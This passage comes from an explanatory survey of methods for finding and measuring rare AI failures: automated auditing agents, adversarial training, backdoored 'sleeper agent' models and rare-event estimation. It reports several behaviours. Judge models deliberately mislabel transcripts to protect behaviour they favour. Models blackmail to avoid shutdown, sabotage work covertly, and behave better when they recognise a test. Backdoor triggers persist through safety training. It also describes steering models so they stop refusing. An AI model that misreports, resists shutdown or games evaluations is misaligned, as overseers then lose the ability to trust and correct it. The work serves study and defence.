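These results show that the failures exist and that some recur, but they are a poor basis for ranking models. Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a model that did well in it might do badly in a scenario tailored to its weaknesses. Twenty runs per model is also a small sample, and nobody knows how often a real agent will encounter both an overruled objection and an unguarded training job at once, so the results do not show how often the failures would occur in ordinary use.

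*Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, takes a more systematic approach. They vary 12 features of the environment and estimate how much each one affects a model's tendency to take unsanctioned actions. They also guard against circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to find an effect and to confirm it. Searches that keep the most striking scenarios are especially prone to this mistake.

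### Measuring one chosen behaviour

Petri looks for failures that nobody has specified in advance. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for measuring a behaviour that researchers have already chosen. One agent reads a description of the behaviour and works out what would count as an example. A second writes scenarios meant to bring it out. A third simulates the user and the tools until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length. A judge then scores each run from 1 to 10.

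They tested 16 models for four behaviours: going along with a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage over a long task when instructed to, self-preservation, and favouring themselves in decisions. They did three sets of 100 runs for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 runs in total. The main measure is the share of runs that score at least 7. In a separate study of self-favouring, the tool reproduced Anthropic's earlier ranking of four Claude models, in which Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer reduced its bias, mainly because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

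Bloom's percentages are failure rates only for the scenarios that Bloom itself writes, and those scenarios depend on which models write them and act them out. In one test, the researchers instructed a model to become increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. The instructed model scored only about one point above an ordinary one when GPT-5 played the user, but about six points above it when other models did. Comparing two Bloom results therefore requires knowing the settings behind them, and Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the current version, advises citing results with their full configuration.

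Gupta and colleagues compared judges' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores and agreed with people most reliably at the two ends of the scale. This agreement is good enough for comparing common behaviours. Forty transcripts are too few to show whether the judge raises a false alarm once in 10,000 runs, which matters when the behaviour is rare.

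### Training a model to search

Transluce, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, trains the models it uses to search for failures, rather than only prompting them. Its first "investigator" models learned to write prompts that might produce a given behaviour. They succeeded on every item in a subset of a standard collection of harmful requests and induced false statements 85% of the time.

Rare behaviours are harder to train on, because an investigator rewarded only for success will almost never be rewarded. *3b1b Talent*, the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown's page presenting research employers, outlines Transluce's answer, the propensity bound. This is a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses match a written description. Transluce uses it to guide reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk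 on the work, adds that the reward comes from a written scoring guide for the behaviour, and gives the example of a model encouraging self-harm.

The investigators searched openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and found previously unknown failures. For example, models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-looking prompts that a person testing by hand would have had little reason to try.

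Transluce published a much larger evaluation in August 2026. It tested dozens of models on 14 behaviours in over 50,000 simulated conversations with users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the leading models were far less likely than their predecessors to encourage suicide openly or reinforce delusions, but most would still help with related writing tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. A search for explicit encouragement alone would have missed this problem.

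Researchers can test how much such a search misses by planting a problem in a model and asking an auditing agent to find it, an exercise described in a later section. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved one such exercise 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and that it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%. The planted problem was there every time, so finding nothing in such a search is weak evidence that a model is sound.

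### Judges that mislabel deliberately

The judges used to detect failures can mislabel outcomes by mistake, and Lynch and colleagues found that some also do so knowingly. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help maintain a system for surveilling citizens. The judge had to decide whether the model had followed its instructions, and the right answer was always no.

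The researchers then changed one sentence about how the label would be used, keeping the transcripts and the question the same. When the prompt stated that "non-compliant" labels would train future models out of such behaviour, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt attached the penalty to "compliant" labels instead, the error rate was 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%. In their written reasoning, judges often acknowledged the refusal and then argued that the truthful label would train away good behaviour.

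With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7%, but the model gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to. Under the original definition, an explicit option to decline also helped, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time. Judges from other companies gave wrong labels much less often, though the comparison may make them look better than they are, because the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of.

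Random labelling errors make a measurement less precise, but a tester can often correct for them. The judge's errors here would cluster in cases where it sympathises with the target, so running more tests would not average them out. The Petri auditor showed the same pattern when the researchers asked it to write a report and label the run.

### Redwood Research's experiment with injurious text

The natural next step after finding failures is to train on them. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tried this in 2022 on a deliberately simple task. A language model received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which nobody was injured. The researchers treated any injury as a catastrophe, and trained a second, smaller model as a classifier to reject sentences that described one.

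Contractors then used software that suggested which words to change as they looked for injurious sentences that the classifier let through. The researchers added these sentences to the training data and repeated the process. At the start, a contractor with the software needed 13 minutes to find a failure. After the classifier was trained on several thousand examples, finding one took 26 minutes.

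People disagreed about whether this was a large gain. One early reader objected that Redwood had only doubled the effort needed to find a failure, when he had hoped for an increase of many orders of magnitude. Others were impressed by a thousandfold fall in failures, but most of that fall came before any adversarial training. About 2.5% of the original sentences contained an injury, and the classifier cut this to an estimated 0.003% because the researchers had set it to reject more than half of all sentences. Adversarial training then brought the estimate to 0.002%, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true change could have been zero.

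A member of the team replied that the attacking tools had improved more than the defence, and that 4,900 examples from tool-assisted attacks were few for a classifier of that size. Redwood later added a note that its announcement had been too positive for "somewhat weak results". The sceptics have the stronger case, because what matters in a high-stakes setting is how much effort a determined attacker needs, and thirteen extra minutes is not much protection.

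The experiment did show that the repairs accumulated. Later classifiers resisted most of the attacks devised against earlier ones, and most of the attacks devised against later classifiers also worked on earlier ones. So the training fixed weaknesses without introducing many new ones, though many remained. The repaired Go programs similarly stopped known attacks but lost to new ones.

### Training that hides a behaviour

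Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, studied models whose failures had a specific trigger, unlike those of Redwood's classifier. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models.

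The researchers also tried adversarial training on models that produced a hostile phrase whenever a certain marker appeared. A search found prompts that made the models produce the phrase without the marker. After training on those prompts, the models stopped responding to them with the phrase, but still produced it almost every time the real marker appeared. They had learned to recognise the marker more precisely, so a tester who didn't know it would have thought the training had removed the behaviour.

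Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted these behaviours on purpose, so their experiments tested what happens to a hidden behaviour once it exists and provide little evidence of how often normal training would produce one.

The same doubt applies to fixes for failures that nobody planted. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies would blackmail a simulated user to avoid being shut down. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests. Their own search used different scenarios and found other failures, including in Claude models. A low score on the old scenarios could mean either that training removed the tendency behind the blackmail and left unrelated faults, or that it taught the models how to behave in stories about blackmail.

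### Describing failures that nobody can construct

Ordinary adversarial training needs an input on which the model fails. Evan Hubinger's 2019 essay on relaxed adversarial training gives an example where no adversary could supply one. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes, published as a challenge, that nobody has factored. A model could behave well until its input contained the two factors. The model could check them quickly, but no tester could write the prompt that triggers the failure. The model might still fail years later if somebody published the factors and they appeared in its input.

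The essay builds on a proposal by Christiano to make the adversary's task easier. The adversary only has to describe a class of inputs, such as "any prompt that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges how the model would act on such an input, and training penalises the model accordingly. In Hubinger's version, a strengthened version of the model plays both roles, and he hopes it would know everything the model knows.

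If α is the description and *x* an input drawn from actual use, the penalty is

*P*(*x* fits α) × *P*(the model acts unacceptably, given that *x* fits α).

The first factor stops the adversary from winning with descriptions that no real input will fit. If the probabilities are accurate, the product is at most the overall failure rate, and it equals that rate when α covers every failing input. The description "any input at all" covers them all, but the second factor is then the unknown failure rate itself. A good description is specific enough for the overseer to work out what the model would do.

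Hubinger also considers a model that fails at random, with no trigger. His formula for the risk that remains after a run of training steps without failure is almost the same as Littlewood and Strigini's for failure-free hours. Both formulas assume that testing resembles use, which is not true of a model with a hidden trigger.

The scheme needs an overseer that can predict a network's behaviour from its internals, which requires much better interpretability than existed in 2019. One reader also objected that a model trained against the overseer's verdict may learn to satisfy the overseer while remaining unacceptable. Hubinger replied that the check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, and that until then the problem is ordinary overfitting, in which the model adapts too closely to the training signal. His answer relies on catching the problem early in training, and a developer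 might not know when the model had become deceptive.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) tested a cruder form of the idea in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They let the adversary alter a model's internal activity directly instead of searching for a prompt that would produce the same change. They reported that this removed planted triggers more effectively than the methods they compared it with, even when the trainers did not know the trigger. The result is a reason to be less pessimistic than *Sleeper Agents*, although again only about behaviours that researchers had planted. The Alignment Research Center has proposed a different scheme, based on estimating the probability of catastrophe, which a later section explains.

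### When a model recognises the test

Even without a secret number, a model may be able to tell testing from use by cues such as an implausible user or a conveniently placed temptation. Recognising a test in this way is called evaluation awareness, and the concern is that the model then behaves better than it otherwise would.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception. Its rate of covert rule-breaking in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model broke rules covertly less often when its reasoning treated the situation as a test, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

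In the sabotage scenario from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5 runs, and no other company's model did so in more than 2. Oddly, Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the model that most often sabotaged the work in secret. It concealed sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion seemed to make little difference, but there were too few runs to be sure. The counts also miss any runs in which a model recognised the test without writing about it.

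Developers have responded by making tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its scenarios with more background detail and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. On Claude models, the new scenarios alone reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so roughly half remained with both changes.

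Most models misbehaved about as often in the more realistic scenarios. That is mildly reassuring, since a large rise would have suggested that the earlier scores depended on the models treating the original scenarios as likely tests. Several models took fewer unrequested actions, but the researchers read the transcripts and found that the temptations had become less conspicuous and some models had missed them. Some cues cannot be removed, because a test of whether an agent abuses unusual authority has to give it that authority.

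The newest tools replace more of the invented setting with real software. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools, and the third version has an add-on called Dish. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes how the add-on runs the target inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, with that product's own instructions and tool definitions. The auditor still invents the results of most tool calls, so the target could in principle notice that the files or websites it sees are not quite right.

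OpenAI has tried starting from recorded conversations instead. The newsletter *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the company found that having a model regenerate the next turn can often replace a purpose-built test environment. This avoids many of the artificial cues, because real users wrote the earlier messages. But a catastrophic failure may depend on a situation that does not appear in any recorded conversation.

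## Estimating how often a language model fails

A search can show that a language model fails, but a developer deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how often it fails. Some failures are too rare to measure by random testing, so researchers have adapted importance sampling and related methods to text. The best of these methods can estimate rates near one in a billion, but so far they have done so only for harmless events in small models.

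### Small rates at large scale

A model with a low failure rate will still probably fail if it answers enough queries. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, the expected number of failures in a million queries is one, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a rate of 10⁻⁶ would produce about 2,500 failures a day, and even a rate of 10⁻⁹ would produce two or three.

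Random sampling is impractical for measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a tester would need about 10¹¹ answers to measure it with a standard error of 10%. That is about forty days of ChatGPT's traffic, and a failure detector would have to check every answer.

### The same request 10,000 times

Safety tests often sample only one or a few answers to each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examines what this misses. The study used 313 harmful requests from the standard StrongREJECT collection, including one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. It used no jailbreaks, which are wording tricks that get round a model's safety training.

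Five openly available models first answered each request by "greedy" sampling, choosing the most probable piece of text at every step. The same models then produced 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request. A small judge model scored every answer for harm.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, greedy sampling | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
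| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These percentages count requests rather than answers, so a request that a model refuses 9,999 times and complies with once still counts in the last column. Even so, the single-answer test is a poor measure of the models' safety. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on it, and Phi-4 looks only slightly safer than either, though over repeated attempts it failed at least once on far fewer requests.

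### Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute and still cannot measure rates much below 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling, with an unsafe version of the model as the proposal distribution (the one from which answers are drawn).

They made this version by activation steering, which means altering a network's internal activity while it runs. They recorded the activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and subtracted the average for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction *r* associated with refusing. If *a* is the activity at some point in the network, the steered model replaces it with

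*a* − λ(*r* · *a*)*r*,

where λ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which removes everything the activity has in common with *r*. The more of it the researchers remove, the less often the model refuses.

The steered model then writes *n* answers *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ to a request *s*, and the judge sets *c*ᵢ to 1 if answer *i* is harmful and 0 if not. The estimate takes the same form as for the simulated agents:

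*p̂*(*s*) = (1/*n*) Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ | *s*) / *q*(*x*ᵢ | *s*)] *c*ᵢ,

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and steered models give to the answer. Both are easy to compute, because a language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes and the probability of the whole answer is their product.

Suppose the original model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 answers and the steered model complies 20% of the time. Assume also that the different harmful answers occur in the same proportions relative to each other in both models. Each harmful answer from the steered model then counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure. A batch of 1,000 answers from the steered model will contain about 200 harmful ones, so the estimated failure rate for the original model is 200 × 0.0005/1,000 = 10⁻⁴. A batch of the same size from the original model would contain no harmful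 answers 90% of the time.

For the driving and walking agents, the best proposal involved a square root because the same start sometimes led to failure and sometimes did not. With a language model, the tester samples the whole answer, which is either harmful or harmless, so the ideal proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model. Building it would require already knowing the harmful answers, so Angell and colleagues looked for the steered model closest to it.

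Heavy steering produces more harmful answers, but those answers are less like the original model's, so the weights become uneven. Two adjustments reduce this problem. One blends the steered model's probabilities with the original's at every step. The other has the steered model write only the opening and the original model write the rest, which then has the same probability under both, so only the opening affects the weight. This works well for refusals because a model usually shows in its first few words whether it will comply. The researchers chose the settings on a tenth of the requests and used one proposal per model for all the requests.

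With 1,000 steered answers per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate rates of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. It also worked on harmless but leading questions, which tested whether two of the models would flatter the user or invent facts, such as the mating habits of the nonexistent Pacific tree octopus. The reduction in samples was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

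The estimates were checked only down to about 10⁻⁴, the lowest nonzero rate measurable from 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a reference rate of zero from the comparison. They also report much smaller estimates, down to 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, but had nothing to check them against.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Steering needs examples of the behaviour, both to find the direction and to tune the proposal. For a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹, a developer may have none. Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, does without them. Its proposal is a copy of the model with slightly altered weights, and training adjusts the alteration to make

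*S*(*y*) − λ*R*(*y*)

as large as possible on average over texts *y* that the altered copy writes.

*S* is a surrogate for the event, a smooth quantity that rises as the event becomes more likely. Training needs a surrogate because the event either happens or doesn't, and for a long time it doesn't. If the event is that a certain word appears, *S* is the average logarithm of the probability that the copy gives this word at each step. This average responds to small changes in the weights even when the word never appears.

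Yang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an agent that gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate could score the delete command alone. Some high-scoring runs would then be harmless because the agent lacked the permissions, but those runs only waste samples. Leaving one of the ways of failing out of the surrogate is a more serious error, because nothing else in the method will find those failures.

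*R* measures how far the copy's probabilities have moved from the original's, summed over the text. Without this penalty, training tends to settle on a few easy ways of producing the event. Other ways could then become rarer in the copy than in the original, and any text that used one would have a very large weight.

The strength of the penalty, λ, depends on the effective sample size, which shows how evenly the weights *w* are spread. As a share of the *n* texts in a batch, it is

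(Σ *w*ᵢ)² / (*n* Σ *w*ᵢ²).

This equals 1 when all the weights are the same. If 99 texts have weight 1 and one has weight 100, it is 0.04, so the hundred texts count as only about four equally weighted ones. Training raises λ when the share is below a target and lowers it when the share is above. Once a tenth of the texts in a batch contain the event, the calculation uses only those texts.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were that a chosen token, meaning a word or part of a word, appears within the next 10 to 50 tokens of a story. They picked such events because the true rate is easy to find. At every step the model gives a probability for each token in its vocabulary, including those it does not choose. For a token *v*, adding up these probabilities until *v*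 first appears,

Σ *P*(*v* comes next | the text so far), over the steps before *v* has appeared,

gives a number whose average over ordinary texts is exactly the probability that *v* appears. Each text therefore says something about every token, however rare. For GPT-2's rarest events at 50 tokens, this fixed the true rate to within a standard error of 0.74%.

For GPT-2 and events with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, random sampling needed on average more than 800 times as much computing time as Iterative Unalignment, even when the latter's time included training the proposal. To come within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time at 50 tokens, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 texts after training, while random sampling needed 92 million. The researchers also tried using only 128 texts after training, on 60 GPT-2 events with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. For each event, they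 measured how close 95% of the estimates came to the true rate, and this margin averaged a factor of about 15. An event with a true rate of one in 100 million might therefore be estimated at anywhere from one in 7 million to one in 1.5 billion. These estimates are crude, but 128 random texts would almost certainly contain no such event.

The method reduced computing time much less for more complicated events. When three chosen words had to appear in a given order, it reduced computing time by at most a factor of 35, and when they could appear in any order, by at most a factor of 11. For a sequence with a rate of one in 10,000, the method took more than twice as much computing time as random sampling, because of the time needed for training. Errors were also larger on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2, which is discouraging for applying the method to models hundreds of times larger.

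### Copying the answers that look promising

Liu and colleagues' method, Weighted Ensemble, generates answers using only the original model, so it needs no proposal. It puts more computation into answers that seem to be heading towards failure. Suppose it starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses partway to sort them by signals in the model's internal activity. If 98 look harmless and 2 look risky, it can randomly drop and copy answers until each group has 50. The groups keep their total weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so each risky answer now has a weight of 0.02 / 50 = 0.0004. If five of the risky answers end in failure and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

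Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the method sorts the answers, and that better sorting makes it more precise. A tester can also change the definition of failure afterwards and reuse the same answers, whereas a proposal built for one definition may miss failures under another. The method probably works best when a model reaches failure in stages. If failure depends on one very unlikely word, the method may have no unfinished answer containing that word to copy.

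*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, taken from statistical physics, to estimate how often an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories produces one that is very hard to read. The program cuts a finished story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favours unusual readability scores. It then corrects the estimate for this bias. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their own single-token events, it was accurate for moderately common ones but found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. They gave it somewhat more computing time than Iterative Unalignment, but they had developed a rival method, so their test may understate how well this one can perform.

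### Random prompts instead of random answers

These methods measure how much a model's answer to a fixed prompt varies. But a model can behave almost the same way each time it gets a given prompt and still fail on rare prompts, as the models with planted triggers did in the previous section. Measuring how often a model fails in this way requires sampling prompts at random.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton posed the problem of estimating how often a random prompt makes a model output a particular target token. Their models always output the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the prompt. They found reference rates by running 2³² (about 4.3 billion) prompts. Parulekar and Liu returned to this benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), with the same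 kind of tiny models (one, two or four layers) and target rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods search for prompts that produce the target. For the rarest targets they often found none, so the estimate was zero. Another of Wu and Hilton's methods uses the model's internal activity just before the output. It splits each recorded activity pattern into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts, so that *n* recordings give *n*² artificial patterns. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is not quite true, and it overestimates the rates of the rarest targets.

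Parulekar and Liu propose an alternative that works towards the rare event in steps. It scores each activity pattern by how far the target token is ahead of or behind its strongest rival. It keeps the patterns that score above a threshold, makes varied copies of them, raises the threshold and repeats. If 10% of the patterns pass each time, nine steps reach an event with a rate of 10⁻⁹. The copies must stay within a fitted distribution of plausible activity, but some may still not match any prompt that anyone could write.

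Which of the two activity-based methods is better depends on how a tester weighs underestimates against overestimates. The earlier benchmark used a score that becomes infinite when an estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by first adjusting the estimates using the true rates, which a tester in practice would not have. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. With roughly equal penalties, their method scored better on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer one. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, the older method scored better because its errors tend to be overestimates. The heavier penalty seems right for catastrophic failures, since an underestimate could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

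All the methods so far need access to a model's probabilities or internals, or at least the ability to restart an answer partway. RARETRAP, from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), needs only complete answers, so it also works on commercial models. It uses a second, openly available model to turn random numbers into token sequences, which it sends to the target as prompts. Much like Parulekar and Liu's method, it raises a severity threshold in steps, but it measures severity from the answer alone. The researchers tested 10 open models for extremely long or repetitive answers, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for extremely long answers. They report estimates from as few as 200 queries.

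The resulting rate is measured on prompts that no user would normally type. Changing the second model changes the prompts, and so changes the rate. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under identical conditions, and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

### From single prompts to everyday use

The table shows what each method measures.

| Work | What varies at random | What stays fixed | Event |
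|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | The answer | The prompt | A harmful, flattering or invented answer |
| Yang and colleagues | The answer | The prompt | Chosen tokens or profanity |
| Liu and colleagues | The answer | The prompt | A score above a threshold, such as toxicity |
| Dorman and colleagues | The answer | The prompt | Unusual readability or probability |
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | A prompt of independent random tokens | The rule for choosing the next token | One target token |
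| Eshra and colleagues | A prompt built from random numbers | The rule for choosing the answer | A very long or repetitive answer |

The failure rate in everyday use differs from all of these. It is the average of *p*(*s*) over the prompts that users send. A tester could estimate it by measuring *p*(*s*) for a sample of real prompts and taking the average, but this can fail if a few prompts account for most of the risk. Suppose ten prompts in a million each lead to failure 10% of the time and the rest never do. The overall rate is then 10⁻⁶, but a sample of 1,000 prompts will miss all ten 99% of the time, however precisely the tester measures each one.

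Small differences in wording can matter as much as the subject. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 rewrite 309 of their requests 25 times each, without changing the meaning or adding tricks. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to a question about the "best way to spread xenophobic attitudes" once in roughly 8 million times. The estimate rose to 28% for the worst rewrite, which asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". Ordinary sampling cannot confirm the one-in-8-million estimate, but it did show that the rewrites with the highest estimates soon produced harmful answers.

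One way to allow for this variation is to forecast the worst prompt that a model will meet. If *F*(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure rate of at most τ, the probability that at least one of *n* independent prompts exceeds τ is

1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if one prompt in 1,000 has a failure rate above 10%, there is a 95% chance of finding at least one such prompt among 3,000. Angell and colleagues estimated *F* from 30% of their 7,725 rewritten requests and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rewrites at random, so most of the original requests had versions in both groups.

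Erik Jones and colleagues had made such forecasts earlier, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). According to Dorman and colleagues, they measured risk on a small set of test prompts for Claude 3 and 3.5 models and extrapolated to a much larger set of deployment prompts. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that predicts record values, such as the worst flood in a century, from ordinary ones. Estimating each prompt's failure rate by sampling would have been impractical, so, as Angell and colleagues point out, they used the probability of one fixed harmful answer instead. A model can usually give the same harmful help in many other words, so this probability will tend to understate the failure rate.

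Extrapolation also assumes that the riskiest future prompts continue a pattern visible in the test prompts. This assumption is reasonable if risk varies gradually with wording and subject, but not if the model has a hidden trigger.

### Why an estimate can be far too low

As with the simulated agents, a proposal that misses one way of failing gives an estimate that is too low, without warning. The effective sample size does not reveal the error, because it is high whenever the failures seen so far have similar weights. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that those weights are not reliable evidence about failures still unseen.

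The error in the other direction has a limit. Importance-sampling weights are never negative and the estimate is correct on average, so it can be 20 or more times the true value at most 5% of the time. A tester who gets an estimate of 10⁻⁵ can therefore be 95% confident that the judge would flag at least one ordinary answer in 2 million. No similar rule gives an upper limit. These methods are better at showing that a model is too dangerous to release than at showing that it is safe. (A later section describes BEAVER, which computes proven limits on such probabilities.)

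Common measures of accuracy can hide underestimates. Relative squared error is 81 for an estimate ten times too high, but never more than 1 for an estimate that is too low. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the worst estimates were for one very rare token, with a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰, and most of them were too low. Yet by relative squared error, that token showed the largest improvement over random sampling. Yang and colleagues therefore measured errors in orders of magnitude and treated an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

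Even this requires knowing the true rate, and researchers know very low rates only for artificial events. Adding up unused probabilities works for a single token but not for "the agent deleted data that had no backup", because no step of the model's output contains the probability of that event. Brute-force sampling is also too imprecise at very low rates. Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion prompts give only about four examples of an event with a rate of 10⁻⁹, so the reference rate itself has a standard error of 48%, as Parulekar and Liu note. Nobody has shown that any of these methods gives the right answer for a realistic catastrophic failure at such rates.

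Long trajectories are a further difficulty because a text's weight is the product of one factor per token, so small differences between the proposal and the original accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 50 tokens, the length of the longest texts in Yang and colleagues' tests, the effective sample size is still about 60% of the number of runs. After 1,000 tokens, which an agent can easily exceed in one job, it is about 0.005%, so 100,000 runs are about as informative as five.

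Switching back to the original model after a few tokens avoids this, but only if those tokens decide the outcome. That is plausible for refusals but much less so for an agent that makes its mistake hours into a job. Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations with a simulated user, but they tested only single answers from models that do not reason before answering. Weighted Ensemble does not use these products of ratios, so it may be better suited to agents if its internal signals indicate a likely failure early enough.

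### When the detector fails more often than the model

False alarms also inflate the measured rate, and they can easily outnumber real failures when failures are rare. At a true rate of 10⁻⁶ and a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴, ten million samples will contain about 10 real failures and produce about 1,000 false alarms. Even if the judge catches all 10 failures, the measured rate will be about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 101 times the true rate, and taking more samples won't correct this error.

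Subtracting the expected false alarms helps only if the tester knows their rate very precisely. Lowering the assumed rate from 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ doubles the corrected failure rate, from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 1% would take about 10,000 false alarms, which would require about 100 million answers already confirmed as harmless. Having people read the roughly 1,010 flagged answers and count the real failures is far less work.

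The same arithmetic applies to Angell and colleagues' result that Llama-3.1-8B eventually answered 74% of harmful requests. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴ would wrongly flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model always refused. The judge's actual rate must have been lower, because it flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If the rate was the same for every model and request, it was at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵. False alarms could then explain all of Olmo's figure but at most about a quarter of Llama's. The main finding probably holds, but the exact percentages may be too high.

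Importance sampling does not remove false alarms, and it can make them harder to notice. In the earlier example, the steered model refuses 80% of the time and the original almost always, so each refusal has a weight of about 1.25. If the judge mistakes one refusal for a harmful answer, the estimate rises by 1.25/1,000, which is more than ten times the true rate of 10⁻⁴. With a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴, about 8% of batches will contain such a mistake, and the rest will give no sign that the judge makes it. A tester should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights first.

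Reading flagged answers does not reveal failures that the judge misses. Missing a random half of them would halve the estimate, which matters little when the uncertainty is a factor of ten. A judge that always misses one kind of failure is a more serious problem, and a judge biased in the model's favour might do this. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection. The estimated rate of such behaviour would be zero, whatever proposal the tester used and however many samples they drew.

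## Proofs about neural networks that control machines

Computers can now prove worst-case guarantees about the small neural networks that steer simulated aircraft, cars and drones. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, so the guarantees may not hold for the real machine if the model is inaccurate.

### A proof worked by hand

Most of these theorems have the same form: for every input *x* in a set *X*, the network's output *f*(*x*) lies in a set *Y*. For a car, *X* might contain every combination of speed and distance at which the car is too close to the one in front, and *Y* might contain every command that applies the brakes.

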